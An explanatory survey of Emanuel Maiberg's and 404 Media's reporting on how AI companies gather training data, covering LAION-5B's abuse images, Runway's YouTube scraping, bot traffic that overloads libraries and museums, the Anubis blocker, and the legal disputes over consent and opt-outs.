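# Emanuel Maiberg's reporting on AI training data, scraping and consent

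## Maiberg's work and the argument over consent

Emanuel Maiberg is a technology journalist and one of the four founders of 404 Media, a small news site. Among other subjects, he reports on where artificial intelligence companies get their training data, the text, images, video or other material from which an AI model learns. Much of this material, such as novels, holiday photos and museums' online catalogues, was made for other purposes. AI companies have copied it from websites, bought it, and in some cases downloaded pirated copies, often without asking the people who made it or who appear in it. Most of Maiberg's stories on the subject bear on whether the companies should have asked.

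According to *Emanuel Maiberg*, a promotional biography from his speakers' agency, Maiberg spent most of a decade at Vice, leading the team at its technology site, Motherboard. In August 2023 he started 404 Media with Jason Koebler, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox. Koebler and his co-founders (2024) wrote in *We Need Your Email Address* that they began with no funding from anyone and that nearly all their money came from paying subscribers.

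At first Maiberg wrote mostly about what people did with finished AI models, in particular the pornography they made of real people who had not agreed to it. From 2025 he also followed the problem back to the raw material. These are the main stories under his byline that deal with consent to the use of a person's likeness or work, or with the collection of training data:

- August 2023: *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*, on the trade in AI tools and images that exploit people's likenesses.
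- June 17, 2025: *AI Scraping Bots Are Breaking Open Libraries, Archives, and Museums*, on a survey of institutions whose servers AI bots had overloaded.
- July 2025: *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*, on Anubis, a free program that keeps such bots out.
- July 2025: *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, on models that users moved to a large AI hosting site after another site banned them.
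- October 24, 2025: *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, on NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from the internet.
- July 21, 2026: *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books Because They're Free of AI Slop*, on ISBNdb, a book database company that offered to find printed books for AI companies.
- August 17, 2026: *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, which ended at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas.
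- September 2026: an interview with someone who had worked in that warehouse, which Maiberg discussed on the site's podcast, *We Spoke to an Amazon Worker Destroying Books for AI*.

Two of 404 Media's best-known stories on training data are missing from that list because Cole wrote them. One, from December 2023, covered the withdrawal of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links, after Stanford researchers found that some of the links led to suspected child abuse images. The founders credited that investigation to Cole in their 2024 letter. The other, from July 2024, covered the video company Runway's use of YouTube videos. 80 Level's *Runway Scraped Thousands of YouTube Channels to Train Its Text-to-Video AI* and Werdmuller's *Runway Ripped Off YouTube Creators* (2024) both name Cole as the story's author.

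### From a page or a shelf into a model

Scraping means copying material from websites automatically and in bulk, using a program called a crawler, or bot. 404 Media quoted Aaron B, a developer who built a trap for crawlers, as saying that the typical crawler downloads a page, looks for links on it, downloads whatever those links lead to, and keeps going.

The result is an enormous heap of pages, most of it useless for training. So somebody turns the heap into a dataset. They throw out duplicates, run filters for unwanted content and, if the model is to make pictures, match each image with a caption. (LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, started from Common Crawl, a free index of the web, and published only the links and captions. Anyone who wanted to train on the pictures had to download them from wherever they sat.)

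During training, the model receives an example with something missing, such as the next word of a sentence or the clean version of a blurred picture, and guesses what is missing. Software compares the guess with the original and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next guess will be closer. After billions of rounds, the finished product is this set of numbers rather than a folder of documents, though a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. If someone objects after training, deleting a link from the dataset therefore doesn't change the models that companies have already trained on it.

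Buyers of printed books order in bulk and can use the ISBN, the serial number that publishers give each book, to avoid paying for the same title twice. FlowingData, a site about data, quotes Maiberg's report that Amazon's workers scan the ISBN before the contents. In destructive scanning, workers cut off the spine to feed the loose pages through a scanner, which ruins the copy. Software then converts the page images to text, which is processed in the same way as text from a web page.

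Website owners have traditionally refused crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Have You Proved You're Human Today* (2025), the older bots that serve search engines and web archives generally followed such rules, including limits on how fast they could copy. But nothing in the file stops a crawler from ignoring it.

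Robots.txt is also an opt-out arrangement, meaning the material is available for use unless the owner objects. Under opt-in, nobody may use it until the owner agrees. The difference determines what happens to everyone who never hears about the choice. When the online course company Udemy wanted to train AI on its teachers' classes, it gave them an "opt-out window", 404 Media reported. It treated teachers who missed the notice as having agreed. An author has no such window for a printed book and no way to mark a second-hand copy as off limits.

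### Should anyone have to ask?

The people who answer yes want different things. Some want control and payment. Craig Peters, chief executive of the photo agency Getty Images, objected to how image generators treat creators' rights, in remarks that 404 Media reprinted in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). Getty had sued Stability AI, which makes such generators, alleging that it copied more than 12 million images without permission. The analyst Yoram Wurmser told the trade publication Digiday that news publishers who shut out crawlers "want to be paid for their content" (Barber and Guaglione, *How 3 publishers are making their sites more/less habitable to AI crawlers*, early 2024). For these people, consent makes a price possible, because a company that can take the material anyway has no reason to negotiate.

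Payment would not help some of the people whose images are used to train AI. Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, spoke to 404 Media about victims who learn that an AI model makes new pictures from images of their abuse. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a forensics researcher at Purdue University, studies hands and knuckles, which can identify people in abuse images. She could collect plenty of examples from adult forums on Reddit but refuses to, because she cannot verify the age of the people who posted them. Her reason applies well beyond her field, since the fact that an image is public reveals very little about who is in it or what they agreed to.

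Manton Reece, the developer of the blogging service Micro.blog, makes a fairly careful case for the other side. In *Training LLMs on books judged as fair use* (2025), Reece welcomed a US court ruling as the beginning of a path forward. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge William Alsup had allowed Anthropic to buy millions of books and digitise them for training under fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying of copyrighted work without permission. Alsup did not extend this to the millions of pirated copies that Anthropic had also downloaded. Reece makes the same distinction, arguing that stealing a book from a shop is wrong whatever its intended use, but that a lawful buyer may train on it as long as the model does not repeat the original word for word. Reece is less sure about web pages. People who put pages online for free hope that others will read them, so Reece does not consider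 downloading them piracy, but calls the copyright position a grey area.

VentureBeat's *Runway faces backlash after report of copying AI video training data* (2024) argued that scraping for training is legal, citing Google, which has long copied the web to index it for search, but added that the courts might yet disagree. Companies tend to argue more narrowly that their sources are lawful. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company trains on public web data, commercially acquired datasets and data it generates itself, that it buys books through regular markets, and that it does not acquire or destroy rare ones.

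The comparison with Google looks weaker to me than the argument from bought books. Website owners put up with search crawlers partly because search engines sent them readers. Barber and Guaglione found that the Washington Post was still weighing the visitors each crawler brought against what it took. A crawler that collects training data may bring no visitors, so the Google precedent supports copying in general better than it supports copying without sending readers in return.

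Reece's argument about books holds up better, but it addresses a narrower question than the one Peters and Sexton ask. A receipt proves that the buyer got the copy honestly, but not that an author, or a person in a photograph, agreed to what was done with it afterward. The argument therefore won't persuade anyone who thinks such agreement matters.

The case for requiring consent also has a problem of scale. LAION counted more than 5.85 billion entries in its datasets, too many for anyone to contact each owner. In practice, a strict opt-in rule would mean far smaller datasets or deals with large rights holders such as Getty, and those deals might not help amateur photographers much.

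### Maiberg's views and 404 Media's stake

When Maiberg writes or speaks for himself, rather than quoting the people he interviews, he mostly complains about copying that takes away readers. "AI content mills are digesting our stories", he told Nieman Journalism Lab, in an interview that The Current later quoted. In June 2024 he demonstrated this by paying $365.63 for an automatic news site that used ChatGPT to rewrite other outlets' reporting. The site published 53 articles on one Monday, and in 404 Media he called one of them a "blatant, uncredited rip-off" of a story he had published that day. Two years later, in 404 Media's *Rare Books and Baseball Brain*, he made a complaint that did not involve an AI model. A post about his book story had spread widely on X, and he said the account behind it had misrepresented the article and drawn traffic away.

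Using AI to rewrite an article is different from training a model on it. A rewriting tool feeds the story into an already trained model and publishes the output, which harms the original publisher immediately and visibly. Training may use the same story as one example among billions. A person could reasonably condemn rewriting but accept training, though 404 Media has had to defend itself against both at once.

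In a letter on January 26, 2024, the four founders of 404 Media explained why they had begun to require an email address from readers of most articles. The previous month, they wrote, they had noticed bots scraping stories that took them weeks or months to report, running them through an AI "spinner", or paraphrasing tool, and republishing them on random websites. Koebler tested one such service, Byword, by giving it the URLs of 404 Media articles. It immediately produced new versions that were "not good" but "article-shaped". The founders also wanted a way to reach readers directly because they feared that search engines and social networks would stop bringing people to the site.

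Their robots.txt file at the time blocked only one AI crawler, OpenAI's GPTBot. Cox told Barber and Guaglione that adding each new bot by hand was "whack-a-mole", so the registration wall was meant to stop all of them. Anyone can still register and then let a bot in, and the wall makes the site harder for new readers to find.

404 Media is a party to the dispute it covers. AI companies want material like its articles, and its income depends on readers coming to the originals. This shows in its choice of stories and adjectives. Koebler (2025), in *Judge Rules Training AI on Authors' Books Is Legal*, called the Alsup ruling "largely a very bad decision for authors", and Maiberg's headlines use "AI slop" as an ordinary noun. I would therefore discount the tone.

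Readers can, however, check many of the facts. Cole's Runway story linked to the leaked spreadsheet it was based on. The LAION story included a screenshot of the organisation's chat messages. It also included long replies from LAION, Hugging Face, Google and Stability AI, several of which disputed points in the Stanford study. In June 2026 a Google spokesperson asked 404 Media to replace a statement after publication. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduced, Maiberg told readers about the request and identified the sentence that had been removed.

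The ISBNdb story faced a tougher challenge. In *404 Media on book scanning* (2026), Reece, an ISBNdb customer, reported being unable to find the passages Maiberg had quoted on the company's website and getting no reply to an email to Maiberg. ISBNdb had probably just taken the pages down. 404 Media reported in a follow-up that the company had deleted them, denied ever buying, scanning or selling a book for AI training, and described the offer as "a test of market interest". The follow-up supports Maiberg's account of what the website offered but leaves open whether the service ever existed. 404 Media deserves credit for publishing the denial.

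### Where the sides part

Much of the dispute depends on what was taken and whether anyone could refuse, which differ from case to case. A link, a photograph, a pirated film and a paid-for paperback raise different objections, but people on both sides conflate them. People could refuse only if they knew about the copying in time and the company would have honoured their refusal.

Scraping may harm an author who loses a sale, but it may equally harm a library whose server fails under the crawlers' traffic. The library has a grievance even if every page on that server is free for anyone to use.

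The last question is whether the company described its own conduct accurately. Reporters can contribute most to this question because the answer does not depend on a theory of consent. Even someone who fully agrees with Reece about bought books needs to know that the company bought them.

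## Image and video datasets: what their makers said and what was found

LAION-5B listed links and captions rather than pictures, but LAION had to process the pictures to build it. 404 Media reported that LAION filtered some of them out using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text.

LAION defended its openness as a service to research, telling 404 Media that it supported "open public education" and wanted to save resources by letting people reuse existing datasets. A university group without the resources to sift billions of web pages could start from LAION's list, and so could a company. Stability AI, which funded the work, trained its image generators on a filtered part of LAION-5B.

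### Counting abuse images without looking at them

In September 2023 David Thiel, a Stanford University researcher, began checking the list for child sexual abuse images. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, had told him about an entry whose Spanish caption appeared to describe such an image. US law bars most researchers from viewing this material even to identify it, and Thiel's team viewed none, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

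The team started with the entries that LAION's safety software had labelled "not safe for work". It sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces a picture to a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. These fingerprints still match after small changes such as resizing. The team also used a stricter type that matches only identical files. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view such images, then confirmed matches where possible. Finally, the team searched the dataset for entries that closely resembled the confirmed ones, which could find pictures missing from every fingerprint list.

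The researchers found 3,226 suspected items, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them. The larger figure is about one in every 1.8 million entries, but the team called its count a significant undercount because the fingerprint lists were incomplete, many links no longer worked and LAION's safety labels were unreliable.

The effect on the models is harder to establish. The Stanford paper, as quoted by 404 Media, cautioned that the images did not necessarily change a model's output drastically, since a model can already combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. The researchers still thought the images likely had some influence. They worried most about pictures that appeared many times, because a model could learn a particular victim's likeness from the repetition.

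### "An abundance of caution"

Shortly before the study came out, LAION told 404 Media that it was temporarily withdrawing its datasets out of "an abundance of caution". It also said it had used "rigorous filters" to remove illegal content before releasing them.

404 Media also quoted a 2021 exchange from LAION's public chat. A researcher asked how LAION dealt with potentially illegal material, and Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, replied that distributing a link to an abuse image could probably count as illegal. He said LAION had tried to remove such links, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

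Vencu was candid about the limits of the filters, and the message does not show that Vencu knew of any particular abuse image. LAION was less candid two years later, when it called the filters rigorous in a statement that did not mention Vencu's doubt. Thiel told 404 Media that LAION could have run a check like Stanford's before releasing the list, and that it did not appear to have consulted child safety experts about its original filtering.

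LAION had also received a more specific warning in August 2022, when someone reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. Seven months later, one of the engineers behind LAION-5B replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway because of the caption. After Champandard raised the matter publicly, Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for abuse images in the data and that "none has been found". The Stanford count showed that this reassurance was wrong.

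Marcus Rogers, who works on cybersecurity at Purdue University, suspected that companies "just don't want to know". Thiel was milder, telling Fortune (2023) that the builders were AI enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures. Thiel's explanation fits LAION better, since its engineers discussed the risk in public and made some attempt to reduce it, though it does not excuse the seven months.

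### What the clean-up could and could not do

In August 2024 LAION released a new version of its dataset, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing the links with lists from child protection groups. LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outside experts had validated for Stanford. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) quoted LAION's explanation that the number was an "upper bound" for links to potential abuse images, because many of the 2,236 were probably dead.

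That is true only of images the child protection groups already knew about, because a fingerprint list cannot identify a picture that nobody has reported. LAION also removed about a thousand fewer links than Stanford had flagged as suspicious, so some of those links may have stayed in, although the Stanford group helped with the clean-up.

LAION also could not recall the copies of the old list that people had already downloaded. 404 Media had pointed out in 2023 that publishing a cleaned version would create a new danger, because anyone with both versions could compare them and identify the links LAION had removed. By then Thiel had concluded that sites should stop offering the LAION datasets for download.

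The surest remedy for models already trained on the old list is to delete them. The US Federal Trade Commission calls this algorithm disgorgement. By the end of 2023 it had used the remedy in five cases against companies that built models on improperly obtained data, including one over children's voice recordings from Amazon's Alexa.

The scandal also gave LAION's supporters an argument for openness, since Thiel's team could count the abuse images only because LAION had published its list. Google had trained the first version of its image generator, Imagen, on an earlier LAION dataset and internal data, and nobody outside Google could run the same check on the internal data. Google told 404 Media that it never released that version and that later versions used no LAION data. Companies that scrape the web in private may have collected as many abuse images, or more.

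Companies with closed datasets may also have collected fewer abuse images, since they can check fingerprints privately before training. The argument therefore supports letting outsiders audit closed datasets, but it is not evidence that those datasets are worse. Openness also had a drawback. The Stanford Internet Observatory noted that an open dataset is hard to clean or withdraw when no central authority holds the images. LAION could have kept the benefits of openness at much less risk by checking its links against known abuse images before publishing them, as the Stanford group recommended for future datasets.

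Nor was the problem confined to LAION, as Maiberg's 2025 story on the nudity-detection dataset NudeNet showed.

### Photographers and artists against the dataset makers

LAION also answered copyright complaints by saying that it published only links. Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found his photographs in the dataset and asked LAION to remove them. TechnoLlama's *LAION wins copyright infringement lawsuit in German court* recounts that LAION replied that it had no images to remove. 404 Media reported that LAION also billed him $979 for making what it considered an unjustified claim.

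Kneschke sued, arguing that LAION must have copied his pictures to analyse them. LAION did not dispute making a copy. Its earlier answer had accurately described what it published but left out how it made the list, which was what Kneschke objected to.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg still dismissed Robert Kneschke's appeal on December 10, 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025). German copyright law has a general exception and a scientific research exception that permit copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The court held that both covered LAION, according to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny*.

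Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* notes that LAION had taken the photograph from a stock agency's website that prohibited automatic downloading. A person reading the site could have understood the prohibition, but the court rejected the opt-out because it was not machine-readable. For anyone who thinks consent matters, this is the most troubling part of the ruling, since it makes the validity of a clear refusal depend on its format. The judgment is not final, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

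The ruling also helps commercial developers less than it helps LAION. Hogan Lovells explains that the court applied the research exception because LAION is a non-commercial association that exists to do AI research. A company selling an image generator would have more trouble qualifying and might need the general exception, which doesn't cover works whose rights holders have validly opted out.

In the United States, a group of artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in 2023 over Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, which was trained on such data. In February 2026 they filed a third amended complaint, which also accuses Runway and covers more datasets and products, according to MLex's *Artists add proposed classes to US copyright lawsuit against Runway AI, others* (2026).

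EVOX Productions (2026), which licenses photographs of cars, brought another suit in July 2026. It accuses Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt of infringing its copyright through unauthorised AI training. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reported that the dispute covers about 104,000 pictures. In October all the defendants except Hugging Face asked the court to dismiss the claims. They argued that training was fair use, that EVOX had sued too late and that the models' outputs copied only a photographic "look".

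The argument about "look" has some merit, because copyright does not normally protect a style. But it applies only to what the models produce, and EVOX also objects to the copying that came before. Kneschke made the same distinction in Hamburg.

### Testing Runway's account

Runway already had a connection to LAION's data through version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which it had released. In June 2024 it introduced Gen-3, a model that generates video. When TechCrunch asked where the training data came from, Runway's co-founder Anastasis Germanidis gave no specifics, saying "we use curated, internal datasets to train our models".

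The next month, 404 Media's *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission* described a leaked spreadsheet of possible sources. The spreadsheet listed more than 3,900 YouTube channels, including those of Disney, Netflix and The New Yorker, and one tab named over 177 accounts whose videos had a lot of camera movement, VentureBeat reported. Another sheet paired keywords with notes on the footage employees had found, such as "Lots of movie clips" for "superhero", according to Engadget's *AI video startup Runway reportedly trained on 'thousands' of YouTube videos*.

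Another sheet, "Non-YouTube Source", contained 14 links. Some led to piracy sites for films and anime, and one led to an unauthorised archive of films by Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. These links are harder to defend than the YouTube channels because the sites had no right to offer the films.

A former employee told 404 Media that staff across the company had compiled the list of channels while looking for good footage. A "massive web crawler" then downloaded every video from those channels. It used proxies, intermediary servers that disguise where a request comes from, so that Google would not block it.

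404 Media then tested the finished model, Gen-3, by entering the names of YouTubers from the spreadsheet, and got videos that looked strikingly like theirs. PetaPixel's *Runway Trained Its Video AI By Scraping Popular Photography YouTubers* (2024) showed one example. Given a prompt for Benjamin Hardman, who films photography expeditions in Iceland, in the style of his travel videos, Gen-3 produced a photographer resembling him in an icy landscape.

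The reporters also prompted Gen-2 with the names. Runway had trained that model before the period of the spreadsheet, and it returned unrelated results, such as generic men in suits. After 404 Media asked Runway about the likenesses, Gen-3 stopped generating them.

The comparison with Gen-2 is the cleverest part of the investigation. Gen-2's failure suggests that Runway added relevant material between the two versions, and makes it less plausible that any video model would respond to a request for travel videos with rugged scenery and a man in a warm hat.

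The resemblance does not prove that the material came from the channels on the list. Gen-3 was also a more capable model, and it could have learned Hardman's appearance from still photographs or from clips that other people had uploaded. Prompting it with the names of equally famous YouTubers who were not on the spreadsheet would help separate these explanations. If Gen-3 imitated them just as well, the resemblance would be weak evidence that Runway used the listed channels. Runway's decision to block the names is also ambiguous, because a company might do that simply to avoid complaints about likenesses.

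404 Media said it could not confirm that Runway had used every listed video, since employees might have discarded some later. But the spreadsheet, the former employee's account and the change between models together make it very likely that Runway trained Gen-3 on at least some of the channels. Runway did not reply to 404 Media, Engadget or PetaPixel.

Germanidis's answer is consistent with these findings. Employees had chosen and sorted the videos, so the data was "curated", and a collection assembled for a company's own use is in some sense "internal". But the phrase didn't mention YouTube or piracy sites, and a reader could easily have taken it to mean that Runway owned or had licensed its footage.

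In April 2024, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg that downloading videos or transcripts from the platform was a "clear violation" of its terms of service. When Engadget asked about Runway, YouTube replied that those comments still stood. The reply restated YouTube's rules but did not establish that Runway had broken them. Breaking a website's terms does not necessarily infringe copyright. Google, which owns YouTube, was also an investor in Runway.

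### The YouTube cases reach court

YouTube creators have since sued Runway. By early March 2026 the company faced four US copyright suits, three of them filed within about the previous month, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Runway AI sued yet again for alleged DMCA violation* (2026). The three new suits rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

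In *Gardner v. Runway* (2026), the video maker David Vance Gardner argues that Runway must have broken through a protective measure to collect video files from YouTube. He reasons that YouTube lets ordinary viewers stream a video but withholds the underlying file, and that even paying subscribers can watch a downloaded video only inside YouTube's app, for up to 29 days. He cites 404 Media's article for the former employee's account of how Runway avoided detection. Gardner wants to represent a class of creators that he estimates at more than one million.

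This approach shifts the dispute from what the model learned to how Runway obtained the videos. Its weakness is that YouTube's restrictions may not count as a lock, since anyone can watch the videos for free. Gardner's complaint lists that issue among the questions for the court.

A New York federal judge has refused to dismiss a proposed class action over Runway's alleged scraping of YouTube (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). In October 2026, similar suits went forward against ByteDance (MediaPost, *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping*) and Apple (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*). At this stage judges ask only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the Runway ruling does not establish that the company scraped anything. If the suit reaches the point where the parties exchange internal documents, Runway's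 download records could settle that question far more directly than prompting Gen-3.

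## Crawlers, opt-outs and the strain on public collections

In June 2025 Maiberg reported in 404 Media that bots gathering AI training data were "hammering" the servers of libraries, archives, museums and galleries, in some cases until their collections went offline. YouTube has enough servers to handle a company downloading thousands of its channels, but many libraries and museums don't have that kind of capacity.

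His story drew on a survey by the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University that helps smaller cultural institutions open their collections to the public. (GLAM stands for galleries, libraries, archives and museums.) Weinberg (2025) reports in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* that the lab sent a short questionnaire to mailing lists for people who work on such collections. Forty-three institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania replied, from national libraries to small community organisations. Weinberg followed up with 17 interviews, eight of them by email.

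Thirty-nine of the 43 respondents had noticed more traffic. Weinberg's summary reports that 27 blamed AI training bots, but they were asked only about "bot traffic". The survey as a whole concerned AI bots, so most respondents probably had those in mind, though the figure cannot show how many. Another seven thought bots might be responsible, three thought they were not, and two had no way to measure.

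Weinberg also acknowledges that institutions with bot trouble were more likely to answer, and that working out where traffic came from was "more art than science". Some respondents had found bots on their sites but suffered no noticeable harm. The survey therefore gives no estimate of how many museums worldwide have this problem. But it makes the earlier reports harder to dismiss as a few unlucky cases, especially since the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members run online research archives, published a survey with similar complaints the same month.

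### How a swarm takes a collection offline

A search engine's crawler traditionally visits a few times a month, loads some pages and leaves. Weinberg's respondents described AI bots arriving in bursts from hundreds of thousands or millions of IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. Each address may request so little that it looks like an ordinary visitor, and blocking a single address achieves nothing.

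A person visiting a collection's site typically looks at an object for six to eight seconds, then clicks one link or leaves, while a bot tries to download every version of every image and follow every link at once.

Websites normally handle heavy traffic by caching, or keeping ready-made copies of popular pages. This helps little against a bot that requests every page once, because most of those pages are obscure and the server has to assemble them from scratch. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, concluded that bots accounted for 65 percent of its most resource-intensive traffic. The library catalogue at the University of North Carolina received about 15 searches containing "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024, and 11,329 on December 4 alone.

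Weinberg reproduces an hour of one server's activity during a bot swarm. The server ran at under a quarter of its capacity until shortly before 12:20, when bots pushed it to 100 percent. Staff rebooted it, but when it came back at about 12:37 it went straight to 100 percent again. The bots had left by 12:55. Another institution estimated that it had a similar incident every day, lasting about three minutes. One respondent remarked, "If they wanted us dead, we'd be dead," and Weinberg attributes the damage to indifference rather than malice.

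Even bots that do no technical damage can distort an institution's visitor records. One collection counted a million visits in March 2025, then cut the figure to 125,000 after filtering out suspected bots. Inflated counts matter when an institution's board looks only at total visitors, as one respondent's did.

### Why refusal often fails

Almost all the institutions had tried changing robots.txt, and none found that it reduced traffic much. Crawlers can ignore the file, and a rule against a particular crawler also depends on that crawler giving its real name in the user agent string, a short label that software sends with each request and that nobody verifies. A rule against all crawlers is no better, because it keeps out only the ones that comply, including the search engines that bring readers.

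The institutions had more success with firewalls, which reject traffic by address, label or location, but these also blocked human visitors. Some respondents blocked all visitors from Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil. A school complained that one collection's protection service had mistaken it for a bot. Blocking by label also punishes operators who label their crawlers honestly and gives them a reason to stop doing so.

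Crawler operators say they do offer a choice. In a policy updated in May 2026, Meta lists five crawlers by name and purpose, explains how to block them in robots.txt, and gives an email address for questions. A site owner can block Meta-ExternalAgent, which collects training data, but allow Meta-WebIndexer, which helps Meta's AI assistant find pages and link to them. Those links may bring in visitors, as some of Weinberg's respondents had noticed more people arriving from AI tools.

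The policy has two exceptions. One crawler may bypass robots.txt for security checks, and another, Meta-ExternalFetcher, may do so because it fetches pages that a user has requested. The second exception is defensible, since asking an assistant to open a page is much the same as opening it in a browser. But Meta says this crawler also supports "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities", which sounds more like product development than fetching a page for a user.

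Meta also prefers robots.txt to what it calls "non-standard formats like NoAI tags", labels that some website owners add to refuse AI training. The same problem, a clear refusal in the wrong format, was central to Kneschke's case in Hamburg. Meta's policy sets no limit on crawling speed, an overloaded library's main concern.

The companies' policies and the institutions' complaints could both be accurate. Weinberg's respondents generally thought that the bigger, more established operators labelled their crawlers correctly and that lower-profile ones were less careful. One respondent's dashboard listed ten named crawlers, including ones from Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, but being listed is not evidence of misconduct. In July 2025, Maiberg wrote in 404 Media that major AI companies "often ignored" robots.txt, though he did not specify there which companies or how often. Some firms also build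 datasets for clients, so an AI company's own crawlers could follow its published policy while its supplier's crawlers do not.

Weinberg noted in 2025 that several groups were drafting AI-specific successors to robots.txt. A better format would let owners state their wishes more precisely, but it would not stop operators who ignore the current one. The European Union's copyright directive could give opt-outs legal force, although Weinberg found it had not yet produced usable mechanisms.

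### Anubis

Xe Iaso, a software developer, had the same trouble with a personal Git server, which stores source code and its history. The server had restarted about 500 times in two days. The logs showed a bot "clicking on every single link", Iaso told Maiberg, and the bot identified itself as Amazon's. Maiberg's story includes no reply from Amazon.

Iaso responded by writing Anubis, which stands in front of a website and gives each new visitor's browser a small computation to do, a method called proof of work. In a typical version, the browser combines text from the server with a number, scrambles the two with a standard formula, and tries different numbers until the result starts with enough zeros. In the base-16 notation that programmers use, each extra zero makes the search 16 times longer on average. Finding four zeros takes about 65,000 attempts, but the server can check the answer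 with one.

Anubis usually makes people wait only a moment. The radical publisher AK Press uses it, and the notice its visitors see says the extra load is negligible for an individual but "adds up" for mass scrapers. Maiberg's story called the load "prohibitively expensive" for bots that visit millions of sites.

That is probably too strong. If the computation takes one second, passing it once at ten million sites would take one processor about 116 days, but a thousand processors, which a large AI company can afford, would finish in under three hours. The amount of computation rises steeply, however, for a swarm that splits its visits among a million addresses, if each address is treated as a new visitor and has to do its own computation.

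Anubis may owe more of its success to requiring JavaScript, the programming language web pages use in a browser, than to the computation it sets. jmason.ie's *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* (2025) points out that the most common scrapers cannot run JavaScript, so they cannot attempt the computation. A scraper that solves it gets in. Iaso, in *My responses to The Register*, claims only that Anubis "helps mitigate" the problem and calls for governments to impose crippling fines on unethical scrapers and make them compensate the communities they harm.

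By July 2025 people had downloaded Anubis nearly 200,000 times, and its users included UNESCO, the United Nations cultural organisation. But the version on AK Press's site also turns away anyone who has disabled JavaScript, as some people do for privacy. Iaso told Maiberg that the hardest part of the work was blocking bots without blocking people.

### The open-web case for scraping

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agrees that careless crawlers raise costs and cause outages, and warns that some sites may close as a result. But it argues that "scraping itself is not the problem". Search engines, the Internet Archive and many scientists also depend on scraping, and reporters use it for tasks such as counting what a website hosts. Blocking every automated visitor would shut out these users as well as the AI companies.

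EFF would therefore regulate how crawlers behave rather than what they can access. It wants operators to obey robots.txt where possible, including requests to slow down. It also wants them to label their crawlers with a purpose and a contact, and to give site owners a way to report problems. It advises owners to cache pages, prepare pages in advance instead of building each one from a database, and slow suspicious traffic. It warns them to think carefully before using proof of work or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that visitors solve to prove they are human), because both make sites harder to use and can compromise privacy.

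Some evidence suggests that defences against AI companies harm others. According to OpenAltFinder's software directory entry *Anubis*, the program's default settings may hinder "good bots" such as the Internet Archive's, although administrators can let them through. In *News Publishers Limit Internet Archive Access Due to AI Scraping Concerns*, Schonauer (2026) cited a Nieman Lab report that publishers had begun to restrict the Archive's access. Future historians will have fewer copies of those news sites, whether or not the restrictions keep any article out of a training set.

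Most of the institutions in Weinberg's survey share EFF's aim, and they hesitated to put collections behind even a free login because their mission is to make the material easy to reach. Some also have partners whose automated tools cannot handle logins. They disagree with EFF mostly about who should pay. Extra servers cost money, and one respondent said that giving bots a better experience was a poor use of limited resources. Another rented its servers from the same cloud company that hosted the bots, so it was paying that company for protection from the company's other customers.

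EFF's technical advice is also least effective where bots cause the most damage. Caching does little for pages that only bots request, and a library cannot generate results in advance for every possible catalogue search.

EFF's more promising idea is to create dedicated data providers, so that AI companies don't each have to scrape every site. Wikimedia already offers a similar service, an interface built for software, and some users pay for its reliability. One of Weinberg's respondents considered this but rejected it, fearing that bots would keep scraping the pages made for people instead. Even so, it is the only proposal here that would let a collection stay open while its heaviest users cover some of the cost. It would work best with companies willing to identify themselves.

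### Objecting to Meta

Robots.txt at least lets a website's owner refuse in advance, while objection forms put more of the work on the individual. In October 2026 Meta announced terms for business accounts that would have let it crawl linked websites and use their content to "train" its products. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, described a form in Meta's privacy settings, and Koebler (2026), in *Objection, your honor*, summarised the story in 404 Media's newsletter the same day.

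The form asks users to explain their objection. Two Instagram users said Meta had approved theirs. Cole, whose account is American, tried it through connections that made her appear to be in London and then in Belgium. Both times she got an error page saying the form was "only available to people in certain regions", which the newsletter did not mention.

Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, although Cole wrote that the law requires explicit consent. The right to object matters most when a company relies on a different ground, so a company that offers an objection form may never have asked for consent.

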